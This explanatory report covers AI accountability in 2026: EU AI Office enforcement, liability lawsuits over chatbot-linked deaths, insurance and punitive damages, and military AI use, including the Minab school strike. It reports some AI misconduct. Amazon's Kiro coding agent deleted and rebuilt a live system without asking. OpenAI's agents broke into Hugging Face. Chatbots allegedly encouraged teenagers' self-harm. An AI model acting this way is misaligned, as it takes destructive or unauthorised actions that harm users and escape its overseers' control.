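The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. Forty people are enough to send questions to 30 companies, but they would find it difficult to evaluate several frontier models at once. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. In a report cited by Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

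Before August the Commission also depended on companies' goodwill for access. In May, KFGO, an American radio station, reported that OpenAI was offering the EU access but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The AI Office can now demand access. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs resources, expertise and political backing.

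Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that enforcement will be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a decision that took two years would concern a model that few people still used.

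The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, were due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay leaves the powers over general-purpose models intact, but many deployers will answer for their systems later than planned. Christoph warned that the package would also give the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

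Enforcing the AI Act risks trade retaliation from the United States. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. There is no public evidence that such threats have changed a decision under the AI Act. But nearly all the companies that could face the largest fines are American. The Commission conducts the EU's trade negotiations and also decides whether to fine companies such as OpenAI, so it must consider European exporters as well as AI safety.

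### Does the Commission answer to European voters?

European voters have some indirect influence over the Commission. They elect the European Parliament every five years. National leaders propose the Commission's president, and the Parliament must approve the president and then the commissioners as a group. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, if those votes also make up a majority of its members. It has never done so, although the Commission resigned in 1999 when dismissal seemed likely.

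The Parliament cannot dismiss Virkkunen alone, and it cannot order the AI Office to investigate a company. Its everyday power is to ask questions. The staffing figures became public because Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and Virkkunen had to reply. This is a modest example of political accountability, but it gives Europeans a way to question a regulator, which Americans do not have under the Accord.

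Members of the Parliament can judge the AI Office only if they know what it has done, and much of its work is confidential. The Commission has not published the companies' replies and refuses to give even the date of OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, requires companies to publish versions of their risk assessments and of outside audits for designated services. OpenAI will have to do this for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large search engine under that law around the start of September (Euronews, 2026).

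Some of this secrecy is justified while an investigation is under way, but it is harder to defend once the Commission has decided. If the Commission closed the OpenAI case without a fine, voters would need to see its reasons to know whether the evidence was weak, the research exemption applied, or the Commission wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

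## Can courts make AI companies pay for harm or stop?

Courts have to consider any valid claim that someone brings, whereas regulators such as the AI Office choose which companies to pursue. A court can order a company to compensate people it has harmed (a duty known as liability) or, less often, to stop what it is doing. OpenAI alone faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), as well as suits by at least ten American states and the Canadian province of British Columbia.

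### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for injury rest on negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Take again the woman whom a chatbot wrongly told that she could take two medicines together, and suppose that she fell ill. To win in most American states, she would have to prove four things:

- The developer owed her a duty of care.
- It breached that duty, for example by releasing the chatbot without testing its medical answers.
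- The breach caused her illness, and a careful company would have foreseen that kind of result.
- She suffered real damage, normally to her body or property. Courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial losses.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleges that OpenAI took on a duty of care by selling ChatGPT in Florida. It alleges that OpenAI breached that duty by designing an unsafe product, testing it too little and failing to warn of the risks, and that mental harm, violence and deaths were the foreseeable result.

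Breach is difficult to prove because nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable. A wrong answer does not prove that the developer was careless, since even a well-tested model makes mistakes. The woman's lawyer would have to compare the developer's conduct with, for example, its own safety framework or its competitors' practice. If the whole industry tests too little, the comparison with competitors will not help her.

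Product liability avoids some of this difficulty, because a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The defect may be in how the company made one item, in the design, or in the warnings. Faults in one item rarely matter for a chatbot, because millions of people use the same model.

Courts judge a design in two main ways. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness. The woman's lawyer might argue that the chatbot should check every question about medicines against a database of known interactions, which is a fairly strong argument because such databases exist. An argument that the chatbot should refuse all medical questions would be much weaker, because many other users would lose good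 advice.

Developers can point to notices in their products as evidence that they warned users the chatbot makes mistakes. Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements contain no such warning, including some that present ChatGPT as a help with managing one's health.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical things such as cars and bottles, and American courts have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the publisher was not liable because the information in a book is not a product. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

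A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts. OpenAI prefers the encyclopedia comparison in its defence against three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In an earlier filing, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim has replied that OpenAI cannot use the constitutional right to free speech to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

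The best-known ruling so far went against the developer. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

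The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly part of the design. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair, since the harm comes through words, but the chatbot produces those words because of how the company trained it. Conway's ruling was also a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### Who caused the harm, and who has the evidence?

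A company can be careless and still escape liability if its carelessness did not cause the injury. Defendants in suicide cases often argue that the person had other troubles and made an independent choice. In the Florida State University cases, the defense can argue that the gunman's crime came between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths. Either argument can fail if a court finds that the company should have foreseen what happened, but each gives a jury a reason to blame someone else.

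AI agents make causation even harder to prove. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the usual way of finding fault assumes that humans act, that decisions are taken one after another, and that the chain of causes is visible. In their example, from December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in one of its cloud services. The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no engineer could have interrupted the agent in time.

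Both explanations may be right, in that someone gave the agent too much access and someone else built an agent that would take a destructive step without asking. Amazon was responsible for both, so a customer would not need to decide between them. If one company had built the agent and another had set its permissions, each could have blamed the other.

Medsker and Virmani also describe a case that the customer won. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. A deployer therefore cannot easily deny responsibility for its chatbot, at least in that province. But the case involved one customer and a short exchange that he could show to the tribunal, and nobody had to examine how the model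 worked.

In a larger case, the company holds most of the evidence. American courts let both sides demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. It may uncover internal warnings that no regulator has thought to ask for. But discovery is expensive, and judges often keep the documents confidential. The company may also have retired the model by the time of a trial, and even if it hasn't, the model can answer the same question differently on another day.

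### The cases over users' deaths

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it also ends discovery, the process through which plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents.

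The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, brought the first widely reported suit against OpenAI over a user's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused ChatGPT. Many more cases followed, and California's courts have combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight by states and five by private claimants. One of these concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

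Google also faces a lawsuit from a North Carolina couple, who say that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. As of early December 2026, no jury is publicly known to have decided whether an AI developer is liable for a user's death.

The eight states have chosen a claim that is easier to prove than the families' claims. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, which would violate consumer protection laws. They do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death or that it counts as a product under product liability law. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate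 a version for teenagers that came out in August.

In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The coalition against OpenAI is smaller so far. Eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued the company in October, compared with the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had already sued OpenAI, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims separately, and they may disagree.

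### What Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Plaintiffs who win damages collect little if the company cannot pay. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy owing more than $50 million, with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that legal troubles also contributed.

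A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. Anyone with an undecided claim or an unpaid settlement becomes a creditor, and usually has to wait until secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million at auction, subject to court approval. Unless the company has substantial other assets, that would cover less than two-thirds of its debts, even before any deductions. A buyer can also usually take a bankrupt company's assets free of old claims.

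Claimants may still pursue other defendants, and Google could easily pay a judgment that Character.AI could not. State attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to protect minors and users' privacy before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Character.AI says the sale will not include the accounts and data of users under 18.

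### The 2026 break-ins in court

Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued OpenAI over the July attack. If it did sue, causation would be unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. The alerts OpenAI's staff received in May and June would be good evidence that the company breached its duty of care. But the damage was largely an investigation, repairs and copied code, and a judge might see much of that as the kind of financial loss that negligence law does not compensate.

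Governments have brought the incidents to court instead. California has sued over them, and the eight states use them as evidence that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa has added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

Besides money, the eight states are asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No developer can reliably prove that its models are aligned, so the condition could amount to a ban.

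### Florida's request for a halt

Florida's June complaint contains ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages, penalties and court orders. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features of ChatGPT to release. If the claim against him succeeded, it would partly solve the problem of many hands, because one named person would answer for decisions that hundreds of employees helped make. Rinkerman (2026) reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

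On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case is undecided. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. In the motion, Uthmeier cites the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and notes that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint, arguing that they have "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

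To get such an order, a claimant must normally show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public. Florida may be able to show this for its narrower requests. If ChatGPT's advertising misleads parents, a judge can order OpenAI to change it. A halt to new models fits the case less well, because Florida is suing mainly over a product already on sale and OpenAI trains its models in other states. A judge in a rural county would also have to decide which guardrails are good enough and who counts as independent.

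OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models, which makes an emergency order look less urgent. It also argued that rules should cover the whole industry. An injunction against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. But a court can judge only the companies that someone has sued, and OpenAI could end a voluntary pause much more easily than it could get an injunction lifted.

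The parties spent the first months disputing which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for an injunction was still pending in mid-November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in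 which AI systems help build their successors.

The suit depends on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce other laws, and a judge can order a company to stop the practice. No statute bans developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or the use of property.

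The nonprofits first have to show standing, the right to bring the case. Attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, but since 2004 a private claimant under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. But the nonprofits must connect their spending to what these companies did, and money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

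The nuisance argument has a mixed record. After a long case in California, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes. Two years later, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Both cases concerned damage that had already occurred, whereas the nonprofits mainly want to prevent a future catastrophe.

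Their most striking evidence is statements by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which makes it hard for the company to call the danger imaginary. But his estimate covers AI as a whole and gives no date, and a judge would need some reason to think that these companies' next models in particular would cause the disaster.

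California judges can also decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to decide a complex policy question. The companies will probably argue that the state has already made its choice, since SB 53 requires disclosure and does not forbid development. This argument has a democratic basis, because a halt would affect users around the world, but only San Francisco's voters elect the city's judges. The nonprofits reply that no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. Companies that agreed to slow down could face an antitrust suit, so some might find a court order convenient.

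Even without a freeze, the case could give the nonprofits access to the companies' internal documents about risk through discovery, if it survives the companies' first attempt to have it dismissed.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, settles some questions that American courts are still debating. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

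| | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including AI | Status unclear | A product, even if supplied online |
| Evidence held by the company | No special right of access | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
| Proof of defect and cause | Always up to the claimant | A court can presume either in certain cases |
| Psychological harm | Left to national law | Counts if it is a medically recognised condition |
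| Limit on a producer's total liability | States could set one, of at least €70 million | None |

The presumptions could help more in AI cases than anything else in the directive. If a model is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, it can be enough to show that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. A court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act might therefore help an injured person win compensation.

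The directive also makes it harder for companies to avoid paying by blaming one another. If a developer's model makes another company's product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. In the example of the two medicines, the woman would not have to work out whether the fault began with the pharmacy chain's app or the model inside it.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not use it, nor could a job applicant whom an AI system rejected because of her sex. A company can escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may give broad protection to developers whose models have abilities they did not expect. The directive also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, though this limit should matter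 less over time because developers often replace their models.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the claims left out. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases based on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani count this as part of a regulatory retreat. That description is fair for discrimination and financial loss, where claimants must rely on 27 different national laws, but European claimants will soon be better off than before in cases of physical injury.

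### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The sums are limited by what a company has, but they can be large enough to matter even to frontier developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

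Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion is considering a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage:

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

If the disaster happens, the company can lose at most everything it owns. Its own expected cost is therefore much lower:

1% × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion

Suppose a $30 billion safety measure would remove the risk completely. Society would benefit, because the measure would prevent $100 billion in expected harm. But it would cost shareholders $12.5 billion more than it saved them in expected liability, so if they considered only liability, they would rationally reject it even if every victim were certain to win in court.

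The real figure would be lower than $17.5 billion because some victims would lose their cases or never sue. Courts also can't pay victims out of a company's market value, as Character.AI's creditors are discovering. That value reflects expected profits, which would collapse after a disaster, long before the first judgment. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning courts.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

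Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, he argues, it should make the company pay earlier, when similar conduct causes a smaller accident. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages reflecting the catastrophe it had risked. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement for these cases.

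In the example above, the gap between the expected harm and the company's expected cost is $82.5 billion. If the same conduct has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss that reaches court, punitive damages would have to be $825 billion each time to close that gap. If the chance were below about 5 per cent, the necessary award would exceed the company's value, and the original problem would return.

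Awards like these would face a constitutional obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be valid. For a near miss that did $50 million of damage, nine times the compensation is $450 million, but the calculation gives $825 billion. The court has let judges consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's case, but it has never applied this to a hypothetical catastrophe costing trillions. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of that catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it.

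Another objection is that heavy damages for near misses would give companies a reason to hide them. Courts could award less when a company promptly discloses a near miss and more when it hides one, but this would work only if companies thought outsiders had a good chance of finding out.

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance the more harm their models could do. An insurer with its own money at risk would want to inspect the company's safeguards and could charge more for dangerous work. Unlike a lawsuit, this would put pressure on the company before anyone was harmed.

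Insurers probably could not cover the worst cases. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon. That is about 7 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, and it also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A duty to insure the full amount would therefore work as a ban. One could argue that the public should not have to bear a risk that nobody will accept even for payment. But insurers also refuse risks they cannot measure, so their refusal would not prove that a model was too dangerous.

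Some insurers are already limiting their cover for much smaller risks. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in several kinds of policy. These exclusions may affect deployers more than frontier developers. A small pharmacy chain could have no cover for its chatbot's advice, and a customer who won in court might collect very little. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate AI policies, but the amounts of cover are modest. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.003 per cent of $10 trillion.

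Nuclear power shows what a compulsory insurance scheme might look like. The operator of each large American reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond it.

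## Who answers when governments and armed forces use AI?

When a government uses AI, elected politicians or officials who answer to them are in charge. Voters can remove the politicians, but not the head of an AI company. That power helps only if voters can find out which decisions mattered and who made them.

### Priorities fixed in advance

Public agencies often have a person approve what an AI system recommends, so that someone remains responsible. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls faith in this arrangement the "oversight fallacy". By the time an official sees a recommendation, other people have already chosen the system's goal, its data and the trade-offs it makes.

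Santoro imagines a city that buys one AI platform to manage traffic, electricity, rubbish collection and policing. The platform sends more patrols to districts with more recorded crime. Those patrols then record more crime there, so the platform sends even more, although nothing has malfunctioned. Residents complain to their councillors, but the council may never have debated how to weigh one district against another, because a vendor and a purchasing department settled that in the specification.

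His remedy is to control AI through procurement. Before winning a contract, vendors would have to show how their systems respect limits set by public authorities, and politicians could still refuse to sign. However, a mid-sized city may not have anyone who can check the vendor's claims. Pamuk observes in *Beyond Transparency* that officials often do not understand the systems they use and depend on outside experts, frequently the developers themselves, to explain them.

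### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual built an algorithm to do so. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and the algorithm matched the ranking to the school's past results, adjusted for how well the students had done in earlier exams.

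Suppose one in ten of a school's maths students usually got the top grade. In a class of 20, about two students could expect it, and the student ranked third would probably miss out, however good she was. In small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes.

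Ofqual released the grades on 13 August. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they had expected, according to Pamuk, and good students at large state schools suffered most. After four days of protests, the government let students have their teachers' predicted grades if these were higher.

The head of Ofqual resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education lost his post soon after. Williamson, who had set the goal, stayed in office for another year. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had done roughly what his government had asked for.

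Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law. Williamson had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any ground that the law protects. The government backed down before any court ruled on the question. The public objected that the grades favoured private schools, a political complaint that a judge might have had to reject.

The case meets the four conditions for political accountability fairly well, except that the information came late. In July a parliamentary committee told Ofqual to publish its model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual published the full details only on results day. If it had published them earlier, others might have found the problem with class sizes before any student lost a university place.

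### Why most cases end differently

The students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them. People usually receive government decisions one at a time and in private, which makes a pattern harder to see. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, an algorithm scores the risk to the child using records from welfare, jail, court and other systems. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate.

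The county has been unusually open about this tool, releasing much of its data and commissioning outside studies, but researchers still disagree about whether the scores are biased against black families. One group found that staff had reduced the racial disparities by distrusting the scores. Pamuk objects that county officials have never publicly defended their trade-offs to the families most affected. Without such a defence, which she calls a "system-level justification", the argument stays among academics. A system-level justification explains a system's goals and who gains and loses from it.

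The US State Department has disclosed far less about its "Catch and Revoke" policy, under which it began using AI in March 2025 to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first six weeks. The department gave the students no evidence and did not explain what part the AI had played. The students also could not vote against the policy.

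Even a severe political penalty may not last. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, which had used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Two months later the prime minister's party won the election, and he stayed in office.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System lets American officers combine intelligence, choose targets and plan strikes in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it turns hours or days of work into minutes. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Google withdrew from it the next year after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

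The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare targets in advance and work in parallel, so nobody had to decide in 86 seconds, but such a pace requires either many people to check targets or very short checks.

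One missile strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. According to press reports, at least 120 children were killed. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, while Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

There is strong evidence that the missile was American. Investigators at Bellingcat, which analyses public footage, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a preliminary military inquiry also found US forces likely responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in June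 he said, "I don't think it was us."

It is much less clear what part AI played:

- **Bloomberg** reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
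- **The Los Angeles Times** reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its findings.
- **Semafor's** sources blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images.

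These accounts are compatible. People let the records go out of date, and Maven may have passed the error on quickly to officers who trusted it. Nobody outside the inquiry can say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

Reports also conflict over Claude, which was used with Maven at the time. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The public cannot check either company's statement while the Pentagon keeps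 the evidence.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). If that is right, officials withheld the findings when voters could have acted on them. The war probably cost Republicans votes anyway, as Trump has acknowledged, but voters had to judge it without the official account of its worst known mistake.

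### Which rules apply to armed forces?

Most AI laws leave out the military. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. If a police force adopts a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

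One reason for these exemptions is that EU countries never gave the EU responsibility for their national security. Another is that a public register of targeting software would help an enemy. The AI Act's preamble also says that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. In the United States, several older checks could apply to a strike like the one in Minab.

| Check | What it can do | Main limits |
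|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify targets | An honest mistake is usually not a war crime; neither the US nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court |
| Military discipline | Reprimand, demote or prosecute those involved | The armed forces judge their own members |
| Pentagon inspector general | Investigate and report to Congress | The defence secretary can block inquiries into operations or intelligence, but must give Congress reasons |
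| Congressional committees | Hold hearings and demand documents | The majority party normally controls subpoenas |
| Budget | Withhold money until the Pentagon complies | Needs a majority in both houses |
| Civil courts | Award damages | US law bars most claims against the government that arise abroad or from combat |

The UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but the mission cannot punish anyone. A prosecutor would have to examine what particular officers knew. If their files described the school as a naval facility and Maven recommended it as a target, each officer might have acted reasonably on that information. The more serious fault may lie in earlier decisions to strike so many targets so quickly with too few people checking the records. The laws of war were not written to judge decisions of that kind, so the job falls mainly to Congress and voters.

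More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had helped to select the school, according to Air Force Times. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon replied that its investigation was continuing. As the minority party, the Democrats could not compel an answer, but they will control both houses from January 2027. Congress used its budget power for a similar purpose in December 2025, when it withheld part of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over videos of strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs.

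The US military has accounted for a mistake more quickly before. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US commander admitted the mistake within days. Seven months after the attack, the military published a redacted report and disciplined 16 people, but charged nobody with a crime. Nearly nine months after Minab, the government had neither accepted responsibility nor published a report.

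### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February. The war began on 28 February.

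Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Fortune, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

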